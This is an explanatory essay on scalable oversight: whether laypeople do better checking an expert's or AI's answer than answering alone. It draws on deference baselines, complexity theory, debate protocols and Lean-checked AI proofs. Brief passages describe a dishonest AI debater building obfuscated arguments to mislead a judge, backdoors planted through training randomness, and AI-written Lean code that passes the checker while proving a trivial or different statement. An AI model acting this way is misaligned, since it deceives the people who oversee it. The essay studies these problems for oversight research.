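# Checking a supplied expert answer versus answering unaided with search

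## The two tasks and how to compare them fairly

A person with no training in a specialist field such as law or medicine can deal with an expert-level question in two ways. They can answer it unaided, which here means searching the web and working out an answer themselves. Or they can check an answer supplied by a human expert or an AI system, usually with a rationale (the written reasoning offered in its support), and decide whether it is correct. Which task non-experts do better is an empirical question, and it is easy to get wrong because the obvious way of comparing the scores favours checking regardless of how well people check.

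One example is a question from contract law. A tool dealer in Ohio sends a builder a signed letter offering twenty drills at $100 each and promising to keep the offer open for thirty days. The builder pays nothing for that promise. On day ten the dealer writes to withdraw the offer. On day fifteen the builder writes to accept it. Do they have a contract?

People can ordinarily withdraw an offer at any time before acceptance, even if they promised not to, unless the other side gave something in return for the promise. But the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, makes an exception for merchants. A merchant's signed promise to hold an offer open is binding for the period stated, up to three months, even if the other side gave nothing in return.

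A non-expert answering unaided has the facts and a search engine. If they search for whether one can withdraw an offer before acceptance, they will find the ordinary rule in seconds and may well stop there. A non-expert who checks has the same facts and search engine, plus a supplied answer. Suppose that answer says there is no contract because the builder paid nothing to keep the offer open, so the dealer was free to withdraw. A search will confirm that the rule behind this rationale is real, but the rationale omits the exception. A correct supplied answer would have named the statute, which the checker could have looked up in a minute. So a rationale can shorten the search or misdirect it, and a reader without legal training has little basis for telling which.

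*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions of roughly this kind from contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants made a first guess, read an answer and rationale from OpenAI's GPT-4, and then searched for about twenty minutes before making a final judgment. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

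The difference between the tasks matters for AI because people already train and test AI systems by judging their outputs, including on a growing range of subjects where they could not have produced those outputs themselves. Recchia and colleagues describe a possible trap in which AI would be most useful where expert human judgment is scarce or unreliable, yet confidence in the AI there depends on human judgment. Using another AI as the overseer helps only so far. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI overseer may share the blind spots of the system it monitors. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and much of it relies on the assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one. If that holds for non-experts, their verdicts remain informative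 on questions they could not answer themselves, but if it doesn't, training on their verdicts will reward whatever convinces them.

### Guessing and the format of the question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish three tasks. Generation takes a question and returns a correct answer. Verification takes a question and a proposed answer and returns yes or no. Discrimination takes a question and a list of options, one of which is guaranteed to be correct, and returns the correct one. An ordinary multiple-choice test measures discrimination, although people often read its results as a measure of generation.

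Blind guessing gets about 0% of open questions right, 25% of questions with four options and 50% of right-or-wrong verdicts. Someone who knows the answers to 30% of a set of questions and guesses blindly at the rest has an expected score of 0.3 + 0.7*g*, where *g* is the chance of a lucky guess.

| Format | Score from guessing | Score of someone who knows 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Open answer | about 0% | 30% |
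| Ten options | 10% | 37% |
| Four options | 25% | 47.5% |
| Right-or-wrong verdict | 50% | 65% |

The person knows the same amount in the top and bottom rows. If non-experts scored 47.5% when answering four-option questions and 65% when judging supplied answers, a researcher could not yet conclude anything about checking, because the different guessing rates could explain the whole gap. One way to correct for this is to subtract the guessing rate from the score and divide by one minus the guessing rate, which gives 0.30 in every row. Giving both groups the same question format is better.

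The correction is only approximate, because wrong options often look wrong and so real guessing is rarely blind. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used four-option test of academic knowledge, and 41% on a ten-option successor, where random guessing would score 10%. When the options were removed from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scores of the language models they tested fell by more than 20%.

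Scoring rules can also lower verification scores. When the same researchers measured verification, they judged each option separately and gave a model credit only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. On a four-option question, flipping a coin for each option would earn credit one time in sixteen. A "verification accuracy" of 50% is therefore well above chance under this rule, but no better than coin flipping if each judgment is scored on its own.

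### The deference baseline

Even the 50% floor for verdicts is too low in most realistic cases. The deference baseline is the accuracy a person would reach by accepting every supplied answer without reading it. If three-quarters of the answers are right, that baseline is 75%.

Let *p* be the chance that the supplied answer is right, *a* the person's accuracy when it is right, and *b* their accuracy when it is wrong. Then:

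overall accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

Someone who accepts everything has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and so scores *p*. Checking beats plain acceptance only if

(1 − *p*)*b* > *p*(1 − *a*)

The left side is the share of all answers that are wrong and that the person catches, and the right side is the share of all answers that are right but that the person discards.

A person with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3 accepts 90% of right answers and catches 30% of wrong ones.

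| *p* | Person's accuracy | Deference baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 | −0.08 |

The person has the same skill in all three rows. At *p* = 0.95, a batch of 1,000 supplied answers contains 50 wrong ones, of which the person catches 15, and 950 right ones, of which the person rejects 95. The person breaks even with the baseline at *p* = *b*/(*b* + 1 − *a*), which is 0.75 here. To beat the baseline at 0.95 while catching three in ten errors, the person would have to reject fewer than 1.6% of the right answers, which would be hard for someone outside their field.

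How often people follow the advice is a poor measure of their accuracy by itself, because accuracy can vary widely even when that rate and *p* are both fixed. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows this with an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. People who follow two-thirds of its recommendations could score anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on which third they override.

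Measured values of *a* and *b* fall on both sides of the line. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave science and engineering students ten hard problems each, with an AI's answers. The problems were chosen so that the AI was right on exactly six. On logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test, students who also saw AI-written explanations had *a* = 0.892 and *b* = 0.475. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, above the baseline of 60%. On RAVEN puzzles, which ask for the missing panel in a grid of shapes, the corresponding values were 0.842 and 0.162, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 57%, slightly below the baseline.

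The puzzle study also had a group with no AI at all, and it scored 24.6%. So students who saw the AI's answers and explanations did more than twice as well as students working alone, and still a little worse than they would have done by accepting everything. Both comparisons are correct. They answer different questions, and a paper that reports one of them can make checking look like a triumph or a waste of time. (With twenty students in each group, the three-point shortfall should not bear much weight.)

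Even the LSAT success depends on *p*. With the same *a* and *b*, the break-even value of *p* is about 0.81. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the students would have scored 85%, below the baseline of 90%.

### Who sets *p*, and what it does to the result

In most experiments the researchers choose *p*, directly or through the design. Several designs recur in the oversight literature. In sandwiching, non-experts use an AI more able than they are, and researchers judge the results against experts' answers. In consultancy, one adviser argues to a judge for an answer the experimenter has assigned, and experimenters often assign a wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it prefers, so *p* is the adviser's own accuracy.

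Ordinary consultancy therefore sets the deference baseline at 50%, which is easy to beat. As Recchia and colleagues note, an even split is useful because it gives an experiment equal statistical power on right and wrong answers. With *p* at 0.95, a set of 48 questions would contain two or three wrong answers, far too few to estimate anyone's *b*. But an even split also removes the situation that worries them, where the judge knows the AI is usually right and favours its answer before reading anything.

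If a study reports *a* and *b*, readers can put in whatever value of *p* they think is realistic. The result is a first approximation because *a* and *b* are not fixed. People who expect the supplied answers to be good will presumably accept more of them, which raises *a* and lowers *b*.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology for yes-or-no judgments, can describe such shifts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on people who audit AI recommendations, uses it to separate sensitivity, which is how different flawed and sound answers look to the person, from the criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem the person requires before rejecting an answer. A change in overall accuracy may come from either, and the accuracy score alone cannot show which.

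*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the formula for sensitivity to checking AI-assisted work: *d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers rejected, *b*, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers rejected, 1 − *a*. For the person with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, *d*′ is about 0.76. If this person becomes more suspicious but no more discerning, until *a* and *b* are equal, both will be about 0.65 under the model's usual assumptions. The person's score then rises from 0.60 to 0.65 at *p* = 0.5, but drops from 0.75 to 0.65 at *p* = 0.75. An instruction to be sceptical could thus raise scores in a consultancy experiment and lower them in ordinary use, without changing anyone's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

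How suspicious a checker should be also depends on *p*. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a checker should reject an answer only when the evidence is at least *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely under a wrong answer as under a right one. That ratio is 1 at *p* = 0.5 and 19 at *p* = 0.95, where a person with a *d*′ of 0.76 does best by accepting almost every answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible result with its own model of advice-taking: leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

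The two mistakes are often not equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) describes a community health worker consulting a chatbot. If she rejects a correct answer, she falls back on her training, her supervisors and her peers. If she acts on an incorrect one, she may give the wrong dose. If accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a right one, checking is better than deferring whenever *k*(1 − *p*)*b* exceeds *p*(1 − *a*). For the person in the table at *p* = 0.95, *k* has to be a little over 6. Many medical and legal errors would exceed that ratio, so a person who is less accurate than the deference baseline may still do better by checking.

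### Reporting both cases, and a group that searches alone

Studies must therefore report results separately for right and wrong supplied answers, because a single figure can conceal a large difference between them. Xu and colleagues took the questions on which an AI model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident and showed lay raters its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The raters had mostly picked up correct answers that the model already had, which is of limited use for catching its mistakes.

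The same split gives the two standard terms for misplaced trust. Under-reliance is rejecting a supplied answer that is right, and its rate is 1 − *a* in the scoring above. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, but that definition includes people who would have been wrong anyway. Suppose that on 100 two-option questions with wrong supplied answers, non-experts accept 70 and reject 30, so they get 30 right. If they would have got 40 right by themselves, the supplied answers led them to get ten fewer right. A comparison between checking and answering unaided therefore has to define over-reliance as doing worse when the supplied answer is wrong than one would have done without it.

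Measuring that requires a record of what people do without the supplied answer. A common method is to ask each participant for an initial answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when the initial answer was right, the advice was wrong and the person switched. It excludes cases in which the person already agreed with the advice, because agreement there reveals nothing about reliance. This method works well for quick judgments but poorly when the alternative to checking is twenty minutes of searching, because a guess made before any search is a much weaker baseline than finished research. If someone guesses wrong, reads a supplied answer, searches and ends up right, the improvement might be due to the answer or to the search.

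A study should therefore include a group that searches with no supplied answer, on the same questions, in the same format and with the same time. Recchia and colleagues added a small group of this kind, with ten people. Researchers should also score that group separately on questions where the supplied answer, which the group never saw, was right and questions where it was wrong, because questions that an AI gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. Across the full test set of Xu and colleagues, the majority answer of unassisted lay raters was right on 49.9% of questions and GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9%. The raters were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of all questions, which implies that the raters were right on about 29% of the questions the model missed. If checkers on such questions had a *b* of 0.3, comparing it with the raters' overall 50% would suggest heavy over-reliance,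 while comparing it with 29% would suggest none.

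## The argument from complexity theory and its limits for lay readers

The idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one gets much of its authority from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much work they take to solve. The theory contains an exact version of this claim, but it applies to a checker who receives a very particular kind of evidence, which a layperson reading an expert's rationale rarely gets.

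### P, NP and certificates

To determine whether 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 90, someone might try the primes in order, starting with 2, 3 and 5, and would succeed on the twenty-fourth attempt, with 89. Someone who is also given the number 89 needs only one division to check it. The gap widens quickly as the numbers get larger. Two more digits can mean almost ten times as many trial divisions, while the single division gets only a little longer. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) considers the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Confirming the two factors takes a split second, but finding them is practically impossible.

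The 89 is a certificate, a piece of information that lets a checker confirm a solution quickly. "Quickly" has a technical meaning here. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which there is a polynomial-time checker *V* with two properties:

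- If the answer to a question *x* is yes, there is a reasonably short certificate *c* for which *V*(*x*, *c*) accepts.
- If the answer to *x* is no, *V*(*x*, *c*) rejects every possible *c*.

In the notation of the previous section, someone who checks certificates has *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. They accept every right answer that arrives with its certificate and reject every wrong one, so they beat the deference baseline whenever any supplied answer is wrong. They don't need to trust the person who supplied the answer or understand how that person found it.

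The definition covers only "yes" answers. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of sudoku, where solving means trying many candidates but anyone can check a finished grid. The finished grid proves that the puzzle has a solution. Someone who claims that a puzzle has no solution has no grid to show, and nobody knows of a short way to prove such a claim for large puzzles in general. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form a class called co-NP, and most complexity theorists believe that it differs from NP.

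Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse holds. Nobody has proved it either way, but most computer scientists believe it does not, which would mean that some solutions are quick to check but not quick to find.

In October 2026, however, a stronger conjecture in the same family, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), was refuted. ETH concerned 3-SAT, the NP problem of deciding whether some setting of the *n* true-or-false variables in a certain kind of logical formula makes the formula true. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. ETH was the conjecture that no algorithm can do fundamentally better, meaning that every one needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed *c* above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations that their AI systems had found. According to Lance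 Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes, apart from a polynomial factor, 2 to the power of some constant times *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*) steps. This eventually grows more slowly than any 2ᶜⁿ but much faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP stays open. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler version of the argument.

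Solving an actual formula is still about as hard as it was. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still about 0.97*n*. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from the paper's parameters that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2 to the power of 131,071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input that large. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for other well-known NP problems, such as planning the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The refutation does remove the support for many results about how hard it is to find solutions, because those results assumed ETH. It is also a reason to be less sure of P ≠ NP, because people also believe that conjecture mainly because nobody has found a fast algorithm. But neither matters much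 to a lay checker, since even a proof that P ≠ NP would apply only to problems that have certificates.

### Leike's case for easier evaluation

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, applied the principle well beyond mathematics in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He hoped AI systems would do much of the research on making AI safe while people judged the results. The plan depends on judging being much easier than doing the work, and Leike thinks it usually is.

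Leike starts from NP, a class of problems for which the best known algorithms are mostly slow to find solutions and fast to check them. He then gives everyday examples. A football crowd can tell who is winning although hardly anyone in it could play at that level, and he argues that the game wouldn't be worth watching if they couldn't tell. Shoppers can compare smartphones that they could never build. Employers spend far less time judging their staff than the staff spend working, and if those judgments carried no information, promotions and firings would be essentially random.

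Academic research is Leike's hardest case and the only one for which he gives numbers. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and that reviewing it takes about 12, with four reviewers spending three hours each. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, once had two committees review the same papers independently. They agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, and 94% of the time when deciding whether to accept the most highly rated papers.

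The 77% agreement between committees is hard to interpret without a chance baseline, which Leike doesn't give. Suppose that each committee accepts a quarter of submissions, which is close to the conference's usual rate. Two committees deciding at random would then agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of papers, so the real ones covered about 39% of the distance from chance to full agreement. Twelve hours of reading clearly produces information about a paper, as Leike says, but under the same assumption each committee rejected about 46% of the papers that the other accepted (11.5% of submissions out of 25%). The committees could also both be wrong about a paper they agreed on.

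More importantly for lay readers, the NeurIPS reviewers work in the same field as the authors, so their performance is evidence that experts can evaluate work faster than they can produce it. The spectators and the shoppers are laypeople, but they can see results, since spectators have a scoreboard and phone buyers can tell whether a phone is pleasant to use. Leike himself mentions nutritional supplements as an exception. Buyers can't test the contents without a laboratory, and many supplements lack the benefits or the ingredients that their makers advertise. Someone reading a supplied answer to a question about surgery is in roughly the same position, because they won't find out in the next twenty minutes whether the treatment works.

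Leike also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog. He expects inputs built to deceive to be much harder to evaluate than ordinary ones. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training an AI model can plant a backdoor in it, and a reviewer who doesn't know such an attack exists will miss it. Finally, he leaves open whether checking code is easier than writing it if the checker isn't allowed to run the code, a sensible restriction if the code might be malicious. Rewriting it from scratch could then be easier.

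The last two exceptions apply more broadly to laypeople than Leike needed them to. A layperson usually doesn't know what kinds of mistake are possible in a field, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. And nobody can test a legal opinion by running it.

### Wentworth's objection and the replies

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the appeal to NP is nearly circular. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so using it to argue that checking is easier than solving relies on problems already defined as easy to check.

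His counterexample concerns computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints a word and ends will do. But no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Running the program and waiting may not give an answer, because a program that is still running after a year might stop later.

Several commenters thought this missed what people mean by checking. One pointed out that a person who delegates work doesn't have to judge every possible submission. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller pile. If you ask for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one you get does, you can send it back.

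Sending back every unclear answer raises *b*, the checker's accuracy on wrong answers, but lowers *a*, their accuracy on right answers, because some unclear answers are right. A programmer loses little by this rule because plenty of programs obviously halt. A layperson, however, may find nearly every good rationale in surgery unclear. If they keep asking for clearer ones, they will favour answers that are simple to explain, which may be wrong. In the tool dealer example, "the builder paid nothing, so the promise was not binding" is easier to follow than an explanation of the exception for merchants.

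Another comment in the thread raised a different problem with sending submissions back. A checker can only return what they recognise as unclear, so if someone is looking for submissions that will fool the checker, the dangerous ones are those that seem clear.

In a second line of reply, one commenter argued that "verify" in complexity theory means checking a proof that comes with the solution, and that Wentworth's example supplies a program with no proof that it halts. Someone who writes a halting program can often provide one. For instance, a program that has no loops and never calls itself must stop by its last line. Another commenter's example makes the same point, although it was meant to support the objection. A semiprime is easy to make by multiplying two primes, but very hard to recognise by its digits alone, because that requires factoring it. If the maker also supplies the two primes,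 recognising it becomes easy. How hard an answer is to check thus depends on what comes with it. This reply saves the principle for mathematics, but the lay reader still needs to know whether what came with the answer counts as a proof.

The most useful reply for oversight separates finding a flaw from confirming one. A commenter conceded that it is very hard to tell whether a piece of software has a security hole, but said it is quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has one. After looking at some results of a contest for code that hides malicious behaviour in innocent-looking lines, this person judged that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Others answered that this leaves the harder half of the problem, because someone can keep pointing out flaws and the author can keep fixing them without anyone learning whether the next version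 is sound. In terms of complexity classes, one commenter said, the claim that a plan contains no hidden message is closer to a co-NP claim than to an NP claim, because showing someone the plan does not show them that the message is absent.

Someone checking the dealer's contract would benefit greatly from a critic who named the right statute, since looking it up takes a minute. If the critic reported finding no problem, the usefulness of that report would depend on how good the critic was at finding problems. In the basic case, though, one person reads one supplied answer without a critic.

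Part of the disagreement came from confusing the claim that checking is easier than producing with the claim that checking is easy. Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), which disputes what he takes to be the view of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for proposals to delegate hard work to AI. Wentworth suspects that most of the goods in his house are worse than they should be, in ways he didn't know to look for when he bought them. If so, buyers are poor at evaluating refrigerators, but they would still be much worse at building them. Lay checkers can likewise be poor at checking answers and even worse at producing them, as were the students who solved grid puzzles with an AI's answers.

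The comments on that essay also explain why talk of NP can mislead outside mathematics. One comment describes a medical paper on the role of a particular protein in inflammation during skull surgery. A reader can look for obviously invented data, but the paper doesn't contain enough information to show whether its result is correct. Another example is choosing the best refrigerator for one's long-term values. A different commenter replied that this isn't a computational problem at all, because nobody can write down the procedure that would settle it, even with unlimited computing power. Likewise, nobody has ever specified a checker *V* for most expert questions.

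### Why a rationale is not a certificate

In practice, the layperson's judgment replaces *V* and the rationale replaces the certificate. Both properties in the definition can then fail, because a right answer may have no rationale that a layperson can confirm and a wrong answer may have one that a layperson accepts.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks a closely related question: how can a novice justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other while remaining a novice? He divides the statements in an expert's argument into exoteric ones, which an outsider may be able to check, and esoteric ones, which belong to the field and which the novice cannot assess from personal knowledge. The novice may not understand the words in an esoteric statement, or may understand them but have no way to tell whether the statement is true. Goldman presumes that esoteric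 statements make up a large part of most expert arguments.

He then points out that a novice usually doesn't have all of the expert's premises, is badly placed to judge how strongly those premises support the conclusion, and doesn't know most of the "defeaters", the further facts that would undermine the argument. In the dealer's case, the wrong rationale has a true premise, the ordinary rule about withdrawing offers, but leaves out a defeater, the exception for merchants.

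Web search, which Goldman does not discuss, helps unequally with checking premises, support and defeaters. A layperson can search for a rule and find out whether it exists, but few web pages discuss whether that exact rule supports the conclusion drawn from these facts. Search works well for defeaters only if the reader has some idea of what to look for. A layperson can therefore confirm every sentence of a misleading rationale and become more confident in a wrong answer. A certificate could never produce this result, which is worse than learning nothing.

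Goldman distinguishes two ways a hearer can learn from experts' arguments. In direct argumentative justification, the hearer comes to believe a conclusion by seeing that the premises are true and that they support it. In the indirect kind, the hearer infers from the way the experts argue which of them knows more. If one expert has an answer to every point and the other repeatedly has none, a novice has some reason to side with the first, even without being able to judge any single exchange. Goldman treats this evidence as inconclusive. He is more doubtful about quick and smooth delivery, which may reflect mastery of the subject but may also come from debating practice or coaching. AI systems write smoothly about nearly everything, whether they are right or wrong, so this cue must be close to worthless for judging their answers.

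A reader with a single supplied answer cannot use the indirect route, because nobody is arguing against that answer. (Experiments that add an opponent come later.) Goldman's other sources of evidence, which do not depend on the argument, are agreement among further experts, appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them (including the experts' credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their past record. For an AI, a past record is an estimate of *p*, the share of its answers that are right. The reader can use this estimate to decide how much to trust the AI's answers in general, but not to find what is wrong with this one.

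Goldman's warning about agreement applies to searching. Followers who repeat whatever a guru believes add nothing to the guru's credibility, and a rumour doesn't become more likely to be true when a third person passes it on. Ten websites that state the ordinary rule about withdrawing offers may all have copied it from the same kind of introductory summary. A layperson who counts them as ten confirmations will be badly misled, even if none of the sites contains an error.

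Later philosophers have been at least as pessimistic about judging arguments directly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to the literature that followed Goldman, distinguishes assessing an issue for oneself from assessing the reliability of the people who testify about it. It calls the first "extremely unpromising", since the experts' training, by hypothesis, gives them a large advantage. That may be too strong for someone with a search engine and a question whose answer depends on one findable statute, but it seems about right for a question whose answer depends on clinical experience.

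### Arguments too long to check

A layperson could ask the expert for a fuller rationale that breaks each esoteric step into smaller ones the layperson can follow. Complexity theory offers some encouragement for this approach. "AI safety via debate" describes a setup in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge, and each can attack any step of the other's argument. The judge only has to examine the single step that decides the dispute. Theorists showed that a judge limited to polynomial time could in this way reach correct verdicts on problems well beyond NP, including some whose full argument is far too long for anyone to read. The result assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

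Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, report that when people played debaters and judges on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, with a few fatal errors among many sound steps. Neither debater knows where the errors are, so the honest debater, who knows that the conclusion is false, can say only that some step must be wrong.

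Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it has smaller factors without revealing them. To deny this, a dishonest debater picks a suitable number *X* and makes two claims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than *X*, and it has none greater than *X*. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without learning something about the factors, which nobody can do. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat a real debate, since a judge could learn to be wary of it. But they found that similar arguments were possible for all of the physics questions they studied, including ones about a melting iceberg and a ball on a string.

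Making such an argument doesn't take much skill. The dishonest debater picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that this claim supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many rounds, they have enough plausible falsehoods to support nearly anything, without knowing which of their claims are false.

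Spot checks do little against this. If an argument has 100 steps and one is wrong, a judge who examines ten at random has a 10% chance of picking it. Length also makes honest arguments harder to trust. Barnes and Christiano's honest examples had twenty or thirty steps when they were still far from complete, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of each one. If errors are independent, a judge who is 99% sure of each step can be only 74% sure of the conclusion after thirty steps, and 37% sure after a hundred. A careful judge might reasonably reject an honest argument of that length, and could not easily tell it from a dishonest one.

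Barnes and Christiano therefore argue that there are many situations in which experts are justified in being 90% confident, but far fewer in which they could write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies the same confidence in a layperson who checks each step. This limit applies to lay readers with or without a debate. Experts think with concepts that compress a lot of detail, and they trust those concepts partly because of long experience. A radiologist may be right about a shadow on a scan for reasons that would take months to teach. Any rationale short enough for a patient to read will then depend on steps that the patient has to take on trust, however honest the radiologist is.

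The theoretical guarantee is also much weaker when the debaters don't have unlimited computing power. If they are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano say, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. This class is roughly NP with a checker who may toss coins and has a small chance of error, so the debate can verify little more than a certificate could.

In 2025, theorists proposed a protocol called prover-estimator debate to try to partly fix a problem in existing debate protocols. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its summary, describes the problem as a mismatch of effort, in which a dishonest strategy that takes little computation forces the honest side into a search that takes much more. In the new protocol, the honest side doesn't have to find the error. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each of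 these a probability. The prover then chooses one whose probability it judges too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the argument about RSA-2048, an estimator could give each of the two claims a probability of about one half. This undermines the conclusion, which needs both to be true, and the prover can't show that either probability is wrong without knowing more about the factors.

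Under this protocol, an honest debater can win with computation comparable to its opponent's, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the verdict on the main one. A long chain in which every step must hold is not stable, as the figures of 74% and 37% show, and it is unclear how many expert arguments are. Someone must also judge the claim at which the debate stops. The protocol is a substantial advance on the theoretical problem, but it does not help a person who has one rationale and no second AI to put probabilities on its steps.

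### Machine-checked proofs as the favourable case

Even expert readers can accept a flawed argument for years. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map until Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. Mathematics now has a remedy that other fields lack. An author can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel then checks every step. This gives lay readers something like a certificate and a checker, so they don't have to check the proof themselves.

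*Asking the Right Question* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how much work this saves. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The proof is long, and very few people can follow it. With a proof in Lean, a person only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they have in mind. In *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, Miranda (2026) describes this as moving human judgment to the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. He also found that, as of June 2026, AI agents mostly could not yet write formal theorems that covered everything a task required, which was a limit on stating the right thing rather than on proving it.

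A large test of the approach came in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by one of its models. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, reports that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean's kernel catches but a tired reader can miss. None of the three had any Lean code.

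The code is weaker evidence than it may seem to an outsider, though. Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault in the checker that could make it accept a proof of a false statement, and Xena notes that there may be more. AI systems also sometimes satisfy a test without doing the task behind it. Lean code can run without errors and still assume an extra axiom, or define a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. Xena therefore recommends certain tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. As of November 2026, nobody had applied them systematically to OpenAI's papers.

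The most common problem was a simpler one, Lean code that does not state the paper's main theorem. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mastodon, the same post reports this problem for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, or about 13%. In one of the papers, OpenAI's model claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a layperson who knew only that the paper had checked code would naturally have assumed that the kernel had checked the proof of the conjecture.

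Goldman's distinction also applies to formal statements. Fermat's theorem is nearly exoteric, because someone who remembers school algebra can understand it, although reading it in Lean takes some practice. Lech's conjecture is esoteric and uses technical terms from the start, so a layperson has to ask an expert whether a formal version of it is faithful. In the case of the refutation of ETH, Szeider expressly declined to judge whether the proof was correct, but he did check the statement that OpenAI's Lean code proves. He found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Once an expert has published such a check, anyone else can combine it with the kernel's check of the proof. They then have to trust only one short judgment about the statement, which other experts can easily repeat.

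Outside mathematics, it is hard to state formally what needs to be checked. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* points out that when a contractor delivers a large piece of code, formally specifying what the code should do would take at least as much work as writing it. For the tool dealer's letter, someone could formalise the merchant's rule, and a program could then derive that the offer was still open on day fifteen. The program would have to assume that the dealer counts as a merchant, that the letter counts as a signed promise, and that no other rule applies. A layperson would have to check those assumptions, which cover most of what a client would pay a lawyer to know.

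## Benchmark records of blind answering and of reviewing written solutions

Outside formal mathematics, people mostly have to check answers themselves. Some of the largest records of this checking come from AI benchmarks, which are sets of questions with answer keys that researchers use to compare AI systems. The hardest benchmarks contain questions that only a few specialists can answer, so their builders cannot verify the whole key themselves and recruit other people, called validators, to test it.

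### Answering blind and reviewing the key

Some validators answer the question without seeing the key. Others read the author's answer and rationale and approve or reject them.

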